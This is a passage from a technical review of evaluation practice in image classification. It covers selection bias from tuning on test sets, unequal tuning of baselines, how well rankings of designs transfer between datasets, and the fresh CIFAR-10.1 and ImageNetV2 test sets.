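Suppose a researcher picks a design on MNIST, gets a disappointing score on CIFAR-10, and goes back to MNIST for a wider search. After five rounds, five designs have CIFAR-10 scores. Publishing the best of these is procedure A with five candidates. If the designs are equally accurate and their errors independent, the inflation is 1.16 × 0.24, or 0.28 pp. The thousands of comparisons on MNIST don't add to it. Publishing the latest design instead of the best doesn't avoid the bias, because the researcher stops when a score looks good.

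Sometimes the protocol itself includes tuning on the target. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes a protocol with two tasks in which researchers choose most settings on the first task, then choose the learning rate that gives the highest test accuracy on the second. The learning rate follows procedure A, and the other settings follow procedure C.

Zoph and colleagues fixed the cell's design before moving to ImageNet, but adjusted the number of cells and the network's width to the size of the task. They also tried adding connections by hand, which did not help. They adopted a new regulariser, which drops paths through the cell with a probability that rises during training, after it improved results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

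If they checked these choices on ImageNet's public validation images, where most papers also report accuracy, the 82.7% is inflated, but only slightly. With 50,000 images, picking the best of ten equally accurate variants with independent errors would inflate the score by 0.26 pp on average, compared with a lead of 1.2 pp over the best published network.

Someone else's use of the test set may also have influenced the design. Course notes from the University of Toronto allow students to use the test set only once, to report the final performance. A student who obeys this rule but starts from a published recipe still benefits from every test-set evaluation that the recipe's inventors made. If they picked the best of 30 equally accurate designs by CIFAR-10 test score, the student's copy will keep much of that design's lucky gain because it is tested on the same images.

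Researchers often copy training settings and architectures from earlier work. Zoph and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks with almost the same settings as Inception-v3, a hand-designed ImageNet network, including the same label smoothing (slightly softened training labels) and the same weight on an auxiliary classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues took one of their MNIST architectures from the 2012 dropout paper, which plots test errors for several architectures. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) note that researchers often copy hyperparameters, code and even trained weights from successful models, and that these successes are presumably the best of many attempts.

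Inherited bias is hard to measure because nobody knows how many test scores influenced the choice of a default setting. It distorts a comparison less if the competing methods inherited the same recipe.

### Reporting only the benchmarks that went well

Suppose a researcher tunes a new method on MNIST and applies it unchanged to five other datasets, where its gains over a baseline vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. The best of the five gains is on average 1.16 × 0.5, or 0.58 pp, above the mean, so a method with no average gain will seem to add 0.58 pp if the paper reports only its best dataset. Leaving out only the two worst results raises the reported gain by 0.28 pp on average.

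The distortion depends on why the gains vary across datasets. If they vary by chance, the published score is inflated. If the method really suits some datasets better, the published score is accurate for the reported dataset, but readers will expect too much of the method on others.

Dehghani and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks affects rankings. For images, they used VTAB, a suite of 19 tasks that includes ordinary photographs, medical scans and simulated scenes. They ranked 32 models by average score on the whole suite and by score on each task, then compared each task's ranking with the suite's using the Kendall correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged about 0.60 across tasks, so a typical task's ranking put about 80% of pairs in the same order as the full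 suite's. For some tasks, the correlation was negative.

The full score includes each task's own result, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is. Most of these models were also pretrained on other data, so the result doesn't directly measure how designs transfer.

The choice of tasks can change which model comes first. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, which give 70 possible sets of four. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models on each set, and six different models came first at least once. In a comparison of eleven models for long sequences, the overall winner didn't come first on any of the five individual tasks they list.

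Dehghani and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes don't report unsuccessful experiments, often to avoid negative reviews. Readers can't tell from a paper how many datasets the researchers left out. It is reassuring when a paper includes a dataset on which its method didn't win, as *ASAP* does. Its transferred cell beat the other automatically designed cells on four of the five smaller datasets, and the results table includes the fifth.

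### Unequal tuning of the new method and the baselines

Two unbiased scores can still make an unfair comparison. Suppose two equally good methods each have ten versions like those in the earlier example. The researcher tunes one on 5,000 validation images from the target, which gains 1.46 pp over the average version, and tunes the other on a development dataset with a correlation of 0.5, which gains 0.77 pp. The first method then looks 0.69 pp better, even though no one used the test set for tuning. A baseline with settings copied from another dataset often has the same disadvantage as the second method.

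Goodfellow and colleagues' record on CIFAR-10 could have come from their maxout units or from their new way of preprocessing the images. To check, they applied the same preprocessing to networks of ordinary units, called rectifiers, in several sizes, and trained each architecture with ten sampled schedules of learning rate and momentum. Maxout was still clearly better on validation data. But the preprocessing and the larger networks had also lifted the rectifiers above the previous best result, so comparing maxout only with published scores would have overstated its benefit.

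The 2012 dropout comparison was less even. Hinton and colleagues selected the architecture that performed best with dropout on the validation set. In the details they give for CIFAR-10, the dropout network has a layer that the plain network lacks, so the fall in test error from 16.6% to 15.6% reflects both dropout and the extra layer. They could use the larger network because dropout limits overfitting.

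Different training recipes can also hide a real pattern. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and the usefulness of its learned features on other datasets was only 0.37 for publicly released networks trained in different ways. After the researchers retrained the networks themselves, the correlation was 0.99.

### Regularisation set for the wrong data

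A borrowed regularisation strength usually lowers the target score. It causes regret, not inflation, but can make a good method look poor.

The right dropout rate depends on how much a network can overfit, which depends on its architecture and the amount of training data. Hinton and colleagues found dropout much less useful in convolutional layers, which have fewer weights to overfit with because they apply the same small set across the whole image. Zoph and colleagues found that ordinary dropout across the filters of their cells made the networks worse. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout can raise the error when the training set is very small. A rate tuned on the fully connected layers of an MNIST network is therefore a doubtful choice for a convolutional network or a dataset with few images.

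The best settings can also vary between two sets of photographs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* took features from ImageNet networks without further training and fitted a simple classifier to them on each new dataset. Networks trained with the fewest regularisers usually gave the best features, though they were not the most accurate on ImageNet. The experiment transferred weights as well as a design, so it is only indirect evidence about procedure C.

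### Tuning on one dataset and evaluating on another in continual learning

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, deliberately used procedure C to re-score much of the field of continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks, such as ten new image classes at a time, and has to remember the earlier ones. Researchers usually tune a method on one such sequence and report its accuracy on the same sequence, and many tune directly on the test data. Neither is possible in a real system, because its settings have to be chosen before the later tasks arrive.

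Cha and Cho instead tuned each method on one dataset and evaluated it on another with the same number of tasks and classes. For example, they drew two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no classes in common. They tried 30 random combinations of settings per method, each with five class orders, and used the best combination unchanged on the second dataset. The study took more than 8,000 experiments.

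On the first set of classes, the methods ranked roughly in order of publication, as their papers suggested they would. On the second set, three of the newest methods (FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO) fell well behind several older ones. DER, a method from 2021, did well on both, though FOSTER beat it in one case where the two datasets were dissimilar. For methods that start from pretrained networks, reported gains of 7 to 10% over earlier methods shrank, in some cases to no significant difference.

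Cha and Cho conclude that the field has significantly overestimated the newer methods. The tuning phase does not inflate their scores on the second dataset, but those scores do include regret, so a method's score can drop either because its earlier score was lucky or because its best settings vary from one dataset to another. The selected settings varied. For iCaRL, one of the older methods, the best weight decay was 0.001 on a set of 50 CIFAR classes and 0.0001 on a set of 50 ImageNet classes. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since only 30 combinations were tried.

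Tuning on test data in the original papers doesn't explain which methods fell. Cha and Cho's list of papers that did this includes the one that introduced FOSTER, but also those that introduced DER and three other older methods that held up well. The number of settings only partly explains which methods fell. In Cha and Cho's search, FOSTER has six settings of its own and DER has one, but PODNet has five and was among the older methods that overtook FOSTER.

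## Do designs that win on one image dataset win on another?

Large advances in architecture usually carry over from one image dataset to another, but the ranking of similar designs often changes. Under procedure C, the regret therefore depends on r, the correlation between the designs' scores on the development dataset and their true accuracies on the target. Several research groups have measured r or a similar quantity and found values from −0.44 to 0.99.

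### Five hundred networks of equal cost

In the widest comparison, *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) drew 500 convolutional networks at random and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. Every network has four stages, each repeating one kind of block. For each stage they drew the number of blocks, their width and two settings for how a block divides up its computation. They kept only networks that need about 360 to 400 million operations to classify an image, roughly a thirtieth of what a 152-layer ResNet needs. Because of this limit, a deeper network has to save operations elsewhere, for instance by being narrower.

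They ranked the networks by test error on each dataset and compared each ranking with the ImageNet ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. They then repeated the comparison with small versions of ImageNet that contain 100, 10, 5 or 2 of its classes, matching each dataset to the version with the closest number of classes.

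| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with the matched small ImageNet | Regret when choosing on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (beetle species) | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 τ |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.74 τ |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.81 τ |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.81 τ |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.54 τ |
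| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 1.70 τ |
| Natural (types of scene) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 2.12 τ |
| Powerline | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 | 2.21 τ |

The last column applies the formula (1 − r) m_k τ to a choice among ten designs, using the rank correlation as r. Picking at random has a regret of 1.54 τ, so on the last three datasets a random pick would do better than the ImageNet winner. On CIFAR-10 the regret is small, about 0.16 τ. The formula may underestimate the regret, because it covers the whole population of designs and the researcher cares only about the best ones. Tuggener and colleagues found that some of the very best ImageNet networks did extremely badly on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline.

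These losses can be large in percentage points. The 500 networks had a mean error of 13.9% on CIFAR-10, and the best quarter had errors below 11.5%. The best of ten random networks has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, chance of being in that quarter. In this population, choosing among ten networks on a development dataset whose results are unrelated to those on CIFAR-10 therefore gives an error more than 2 pp higher, on average, than choosing on CIFAR-10 itself.

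Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the changes in ranking. Tuggener and colleagues trained two middling architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10, with errors near 11.9% and 14.5%, and the two sets of results hardly overlapped.

The subject of the images is a poor guide to which datasets rank designs similarly. Natural contains ordinary photographs of scenes, as ImageNet partly does, but its ranking is negatively correlated with ImageNet's. Insects, which contains images of museum beetles, gives almost the same ranking as ImageNet. The rankings on coral reefs, skin lesions and the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 correlate with each other at 0.69, although the images look nothing alike.

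### Number of classes, depth and width

ImageNet and Insects have by far the most classes, so Tuggener and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes directly. The ranking of designs on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes was almost the same as on all 1,000. The agreement weakened with fewer classes and disappeared with only two, although the pictures still came from ImageNet. Matching the class count raised the average correlation with the eight other datasets from 0.19 to 0.51.

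Using fewer classes also reduces the number of training images, so a control kept all 1,000 classes but only 10 images of each. Its ranking of designs agreed slightly better with the rankings on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline than full ImageNet's did, but the ten-class version's agreed much better. Most of the gain therefore comes from reducing the number of classes rather than the amount of data. Even with class counts matched, the correlations for Natural, Powerline and Concrete are all below 0.3, so class count leaves much unexplained.

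The best depth and width depend on the dataset. On full ImageNet, the best networks have at least ten blocks, and wider networks tend to have lower errors. As the number of classes falls, width helps less and deeper networks begin to have higher errors. The correlation between depth and error is −0.21 on full ImageNet, 0.51 with five classes and 0.43 with two. The best networks on CIFAR-100, Natural and Powerline all have fewer than ten blocks.

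Tuggener and colleagues ruled out overfitting as the explanation. An overfitted network has a low training error, but on those three datasets the deeper networks also had higher errors on their training images. The deeper networks were apparently harder to train in the time available, and stronger regularisation would not have helped them.

This seems to conflict with the ResNets that Fregonara and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which improved with every increase in depth from 20 to 56 layers. But the deeper ResNets also did more computation. When computation is fixed, adding depth leaves fewer operations for width.

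Short training is a possible weakness of the study. The networks had 10 passes through the training images on ImageNet, where standard recipes use 90 or more, and 20 or 30 on the other datasets. Tuggener and colleagues retrained all 500 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and, separately, with a first layer better suited to tiny images. Errors fell sharply in both cases, but the correlation with ImageNet became slightly lower. On Natural and Powerline, they trained the five best and five worst networks for five times as long and saw only one clear change of order. These checks support the rankings on the other datasets, but none involved longer training on ImageNet, so the ImageNet ranking may partly reflect how quickly the networks learn.

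### Nine landmark architectures on an unrelated dataset

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but made it differ in most other ways. They took the classes from an English dictionary database, excluding every ImageNet class. They took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, using a language model to match captions to class definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was correct on 97% of images.

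Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures from scratch on the new dataset, from AlexNet (2012) to a vision transformer and the most recent convolutional networks. Because they knew which ranking they hoped or feared to see, they could have kept adjusting a disappointing network until it ranked where they wanted. To prevent this, they decided in advance which few settings to tune and gave every architecture the same number of tuning runs. They started from each architecture's ImageNet settings and widened the search only if a network failed to train.

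The nine architectures finished in the same order as on ImageNet. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 362,880. Accuracy rose from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on the new dataset, so the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Across all nine, the accuracies relative to AlexNet on the two datasets fit a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

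Absolute accuracy did not transfer, since the best network lost about 25 percentage points. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude more generally that ImageNet supports conclusions about how models rank far better than conclusions about their error rates on other tasks. The ImageNot result is strong evidence for that view for landmark architectures, but much weaker evidence about choosing among thirty variants of one network, the usual situation under procedure C.

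The new dataset also has the same number of classes as ImageNet and nearly as many images per class. Tuggener and colleagues had identified class count as a main cause of changes in ranking. Because Salaudeen and Hardt kept that number the same, their result doesn't contradict the class-count experiment. Their result also resembles what Tuggener and colleagues found for Insects.

### Web photographs and practical images

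Most applied work starts from ImageNet weights and continues training on the target dataset, which is called fine-tuning. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for 16 networks on 12 datasets, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately each time. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on the 12 datasets after fine-tuning, and 0.55 after training from scratch.

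The correlation for training from scratch, the one that matters for procedure C, is an average over two very different groups of datasets. It was 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images and 0.29, too low to distinguish from zero, on the seven smaller ones. The researchers suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects both a network's capacity and how well its built-in assumptions suit images, and that capacity matters less on a small dataset.

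Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of those datasets came from web searches, as ImageNet did. They assembled six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes and fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks on them, tuning the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and schedule for each network. Across all 19 networks, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the six datasets. Among the networks above 70%, higher ImageNet accuracy brought much less improvement.

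| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 pp of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Protein microscopy | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 points |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 points |
| Satellite land use | 0.05 | 0.0 points |

Each dataset has its own performance measure, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table covers only the networks above 70%. The correlation alone can mislead. For example, ImageNet accuracy predicts the order of the networks best on the melanoma dataset, but the networks perform so similarly there that choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

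The line for the satellite images is probably flat because the task is too easy. Every network above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% of them right. On the eye-disease images, newer architectures contributed almost nothing even though there was room to improve. Stronger colour and geometric distortion of the training images raised the score by about 3 points, and the winner of the public competition scored 93.6, against 89.6 for the researchers' own best entry.

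Fang and colleagues think the source of the images matters most. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, their six datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 web-scraped ones. They also reject class count as the explanation for their results, because the same procedure gave a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The networks' ImageNet accuracy mattered more for protein microscopy than for photographs of leaves, so the pictures' apparent resemblance to ImageNet was again a poor guide to how much that accuracy mattered.

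A network's performance on the other practical datasets was a better predictor than its ImageNet accuracy. In statistical tests, using its average performance on the other five datasets alongside ImageNet accuracy improved the prediction for every dataset except the satellite images.

### Why the studies disagree

All four studies include CIFAR-10. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation with ImageNet, while Fang and colleagues found a strong positive one after fine-tuning. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports a correlation of 0.86 for training from scratch on its larger datasets, which include CIFAR-10. Salaudeen and Hardt trained their nine architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, with three random starts each, and found the same order as on ImageNet within the error bars, though those bars overlapped for most of the best networks.

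The main difference is probably the range of designs. Suppose a design's accuracy is the sum of a general part, which is the same on both datasets and has a standard deviation G across designs, and a part specific to each dataset, with a standard deviation D. The correlation between the two datasets is then

r = G² / (G² + D²).

Architectures with accuracies spread evenly from 57% to 85% have a G of about 8 pp, so r is 0.98 if D is 1 pp. With the same D, r is 0.5 if G is 1 pp and 0.2 if G is 0.5 pp. Rankings on the same two datasets can therefore be almost identical for a decade of architectures and quite different for thirty variants of one of them.

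Tuggener and colleagues fixed the amount of computation, which removed much of what makes one network better than another on every dataset. The remaining differences were in how the networks used that computation, and the best way to use it varies between datasets. The networks still differed a lot in accuracy, so the small correlations aren't caused by noise hiding tiny differences. The formula also can't produce a negative r. A negative correlation requires a feature that helps on one dataset and hurts on the other, as depth does in their population.

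The range of accuracies can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 networks in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* cover roughly the same range as those for which Fang and colleagues found almost no trend. Part of the difference comes from averaging. The peculiarities of each dataset partly cancel, so a correlation with the average of 12 datasets is higher than a typical correlation with one. The rest presumably comes from the images themselves, as Fang and colleagues argue.

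When Tuggener and colleagues fine-tuned their 500 networks from ImageNet weights, the correlation with ImageNet rose most on the datasets where those weights reduced errors most, such as Natural, and changed little on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain the disagreement about CIFAR-10. Image size might contribute, because *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet size, while Tuggener and colleagues left them at 32 pixels.

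### The same trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet

Some studies test the trained network itself on new images, without retraining it. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. All 12 used the same 50-layer ResNet, so they differed only in training. The researchers trained a final classifying layer on ImageNet for each method, then measured accuracy on five variants of the ImageNet test images.

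Accuracy on each of the two closest variants had a correlation of 0.99 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. One variant uses the ordinary validation images with improved labels, so part of the agreement is automatic, because a network that happens to do well on those images gains on both measures. The other, ImageNetV2, is a newly collected test set.

On three more distant variants, the correlation was about 0.6. The top two methods on ImageNet, DINO (75.1%) and SwAV (75.0%), came seventh and eighth on artistic renditions of the same objects. MoCo, third on ImageNet with 74.4%, came first on both renditions and sketches, with a 4.5 pp lead on sketches. DINO's 0.7 pp lead over MoCo on ImageNet therefore did not predict which would be more accurate on renditions or sketches.

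The third distant variant is less informative. It consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, and all 12 methods scored between 1.1% and 3.3%. Accuracies this close to zero give little basis for ranking the methods, as do accuracies close to 100%.

These results concern distribution shift, and the ranking could change if each method also trained on sketches. They are a warning for anyone deploying a network unchanged, but only indirect evidence about a design that will be trained again. Rankings change less when the images differ only moderately. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on one new set of images and 0.87 with accuracy on a second. One classifier had a reliable lead in 127 pairs on the first set and 79 on the second, and none of these pairs met the paper's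 test for a reversal.

### MNIST as a development dataset

MNIST is a weak development dataset because almost any reasonable design does well on it. Fang and colleagues use it as their example of a target dataset on which better ImageNet networks can't improve much on mediocre ones, which already reach 99% accuracy.

Few published studies compare full MNIST rankings with CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST rankings, so the best evidence comes from other saturated datasets. Concrete is the closest to MNIST in the study by Tuggener and colleagues. All 500 networks had errors between 0 and 0.5% on it, and their accuracy had a correlation of 0.001 with their accuracy on ImageNet. For datasets this easy, Tuggener and colleagues advise choosing simple networks that need few resources. On the satellite images, where most networks passed 99% accuracy, the slope was zero.

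Saturation weakens a development dataset because the true differences shrink until they are no larger than the sampling error. Let τ_M be the standard deviation of the designs' true MNIST accuracies and σ_M the standard error of one MNIST score. If r is the correlation between true accuracies on MNIST and on the target, the correlation that the researcher actually gets to use is

r τ_M / √(τ_M² + σ_M²).

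At 99.5% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the sampling standard error σ_M is 0.07 pp. The table assumes ten designs whose CIFAR-10 accuracies have a spread of 1 pp, with a true correlation of 0.5 between their accuracies on the two datasets. The sampling errors are independent.

| Spread of true MNIST accuracies (τ_M) | Usable correlation | Regret on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger than 0.07 pp | 0.50 | 0.77 pp |
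| 0.10 pp | 0.41 | 0.91 pp |
| 0.05 pp | 0.29 | 1.09 pp |
| 0.02 pp | 0.14 | 1.33 pp |
| Choice at random | 0 | 1.54 pp |

With a spread of 0.05 pp, ten designs typically differ by a handful of digits out of 10,000, and a researcher who picks the winner recovers less than a third of the possible gain. The networks are tested on the same digits, so their errors are not independent and the true regret is somewhat smaller. Adding the 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed would reduce the regret in that row to about 0.87 pp. More digits can't raise r, though, and its assumed value of 0.5 is a guess. Tuggener and colleagues found an r of 0.45 between CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, both of which contain photographs of everyday things, so r would probably be lower for handwritten digits.

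The one direct example goes in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. *A Novel Framework for Neural Architecture Search in the Hill Climbing Domain* (2021) took an architecture that a search program had found on CIFAR-10 and trained it on MNIST. Its error of 0.28% would have been among the ten lowest published by June 2018, when the record was 0.18%. The difference from the record is 28 mistakes against 18, or about one and a half standard errors. The result shows that an architecture that works well on photographs can also work well on digits. It doesn't show whether the ranking of designs transfers, because it covers only one design and many others would have scored nearly as well.

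MNIST is still useful for finding designs that don't work at all. A learning rate that makes training collapse, or a mistake in the code, lowers MNIST accuracy by far more than 0.07 pp. It makes sense to rule out such failures on MNIST and then choose among the remaining designs on a harder dataset.

### Better stand-ins for an expensive target

If a search on the target dataset would take too much computation, several alternatives are likely to rank designs better than MNIST does. The class-count experiment suggests one of them, which is to take a subset of a large dataset so that it has about as many classes as the target. For CIFAR-10, using ten ImageNet classes would have cut the regret among ten designs from 1.70 τ to about 0.85 τ, with far less computation than using all 1,000.

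Another option is to tune on a lower-resolution copy of the target dataset. *Speeding up the Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shrank a dataset's images and compared the effects of various settings at each size. On CK+, a facial expression dataset, the learning rate affected the validation error in much the same way at every size, and a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 with one hidden layer worked well at all of them. Only the resolution changed, so this transfer is much easier than one from digits to photographs.

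For automatic architecture search, the choice of development dataset may matter less than people expect. *NASTransfer* (2020) compared several search methods on ImageNet, running each search on either a small sample of ImageNet or an unrelated small dataset such as CIFAR-10. On average, the resulting networks did about equally well, but networks drawn at random from the same search space were also very competitive. If nearly every network in the search space is good, even a poor development dataset does little harm. However, particular combinations of search method and development dataset did significantly outperform random choice.

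Using several development datasets also helps, but the benefit grows slowly as datasets are added. *HARENA* (2026) ranked network architectures that recognise human activities from motion sensors, not images, by their average score on one group of datasets and again on a separate group of the same size. With five datasets in each group, about one pair of architectures in four changed order, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.5. With 14 in each group, about one pair in six still changed order.

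### Weight decay and dropout settings

Regularisation strengths transfer less reliably than architectures, and a wrong value can substantially reduce accuracy. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) tuned an ordinary classifier separately on six small datasets, most with about 50 training images per class. The datasets covered everyday photographs, birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. For each one, they compared 100 to 250 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size on a validation split.

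The best weight decay ranged from 0.00041 to 0.018, a factor of 44, and the best learning rates differed by a factor of about 11. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a later and longer benchmark, gives the same ranges. Some of the variation is surely due to chance, because several combinations may have been almost equally good on a small validation split. But an experiment with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images shows that some of it is real. A typical default, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, gave about 46% accuracy, while the best combination gave about 58%.

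That 12 pp regret comes entirely from borrowed settings, and it is bigger than the gap between most rival methods. Borrowed settings also distorted published comparisons. Brigato and colleagues found that two earlier papers had reported 46.5% and 52.2% for the plain classifier on a similar subset of CIFAR-10, where careful tuning reached 58.2%. The defaults came from work on large datasets, and a network with 50 images per class needs much stronger regularisation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 6,000 and 5,000 training images per class, so using one dataset's weight decay on the other should do less harm than in this example. But digits are far easier to learn than photographs, so the right strength could still differ.

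Weight decay can't be transferred on its own, because its best value depends on the learning rate. Across all the methods that Brigato and colleagues tuned, the logarithms of the two had a correlation of −0.58, so higher learning rates tended to go with weaker weight decay. This dependence also appears on a single dataset. In *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018), a training schedule that raised the learning rate to 1.0 worked on ImageNet only with a much smaller weight decay than usual, and values between 0.000003 and 0.00001 were best for a 50-layer ResNet. The standard ImageNet recipe that Salaudeen and Hardt used for a 152-layer ResNet has a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. A researcher who copies a weight decay but changes the learning rate schedule therefore also changes the effective regularisation.

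Salaudeen and Hardt started from the ImageNet settings, including weight decay, and the architectures kept their ranking on the new dataset. But they report that the ImageNet architectures did not readily train well there without some tuning, and they warn that their final settings may not be the best ones. Preserving the order of architectures that differ by many points requires much less than finding the best setting for any of them.

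*Efficient Hyperparameter Importance Assessment for CNNs* (2024) estimated how much each setting affects performance by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks on ten image datasets. The number of convolutional layers mattered most, followed by the learning rate and the dropout rate. Dropout is therefore one of the settings that most need care, but its high average importance doesn't show whether its best value changes from one dataset to another.

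Some regularisers help on one dataset and hurt on another. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* compares a network called Inception v4 fine-tuned with and without an auxiliary classifier, an extra output partway through the network that acts as a regulariser. The classifier improved accuracy on food, aircraft and pet photographs, but reduced it on CIFAR-100, textures and flowers. The benefit of data augmentation, which distorts the training images to limit overfitting, also varies between datasets. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of two augmentation methods, and both raised its ImageNet accuracy. When they fine-tuned the two networks on camera-trap and eye-disease images, only one of the methods had improved the results.

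## What do fresh test sets show about years of test-set reuse?

By 2019, researchers had been scoring networks on the same CIFAR-10 test images for ten years and on the same MNIST digits for twenty-five. Many of the designs they tested were variations on earlier ones that had scored well on those images. Designing models in response to earlier results on the same test set can inflate their scores, a problem called adaptive overfitting. In the worst case, the error from testing k designs on n images grows with √(k/n). For 1,000 designs and 10,000 images, that is 0.32, which is large enough to make the scores meaningless.

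A researcher can measure how much test-set reuse has inflated reported accuracy by scoring old networks on new images from the same source. Nobody could have tuned the earlier designs to those images, so the new scores have no selection bias.

### Three reasons for a drop in accuracy

A network may score lower on new images even if its old score was honest. Let S be the old test set and D the population it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its population. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

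acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)].

The adaptivity gap, acc(S) − acc(D), is the amount by which the old score is inflated. The distribution gap, acc(D) − acc(D′), arises if the new images are systematically harder or easier than the old ones. The remaining term, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is the sampling error of the new test set. With 10,000 new images, its 95% range is at most ± 1 pp, so it can't explain a drop of 10 pp.

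A single network is not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues scored many networks of different ages. They assumed that later networks had been through more rounds of test-tuning and so should have larger adaptivity gaps.

### How Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, which filed each picture under a search keyword, and it left some pictures unused for every keyword. Recht and colleagues found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common per class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. The mix of keywords matters because a keyword can be narrower than its class; for example, the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher, in the role of the original student labellers, picked about 9,000 candidates, and another, in the role of the original supervisors,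 rejected unclear ones. The team then sampled about 2,000 images with the same keyword mix as CIFAR-10 and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images to produce CIFAR-10.1.

To replicate the ImageNet validation set, they downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, mostly uploaded in the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the search results by date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on networks trained on ImageNet. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

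The grids also contained some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. They removed near-duplicates and wrong labels by hand, which left the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, they ran no classifiers on the new images until the collection was complete. For ImageNet, they used a trained VGG network during collection because comparing its internal features was one of three ways they found near-duplicates.

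### Lower scores in almost the same order

Every network scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives examples from the 34 CIFAR-10 models and more than 60 ImageNet models. Random features are a method from before the era of deep convolutional networks.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
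| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 pp | 1 to 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 pp | 16 to 14 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 pp | 23 to 24 |
| CIFAR-10: early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 pp | 30 to 30 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 pp | 31 to 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 pp | 1 to 3 |
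| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 pp | 4 to 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 pp | 21 to 21 |
| ImageNet: VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 pp | 43 to 44 |
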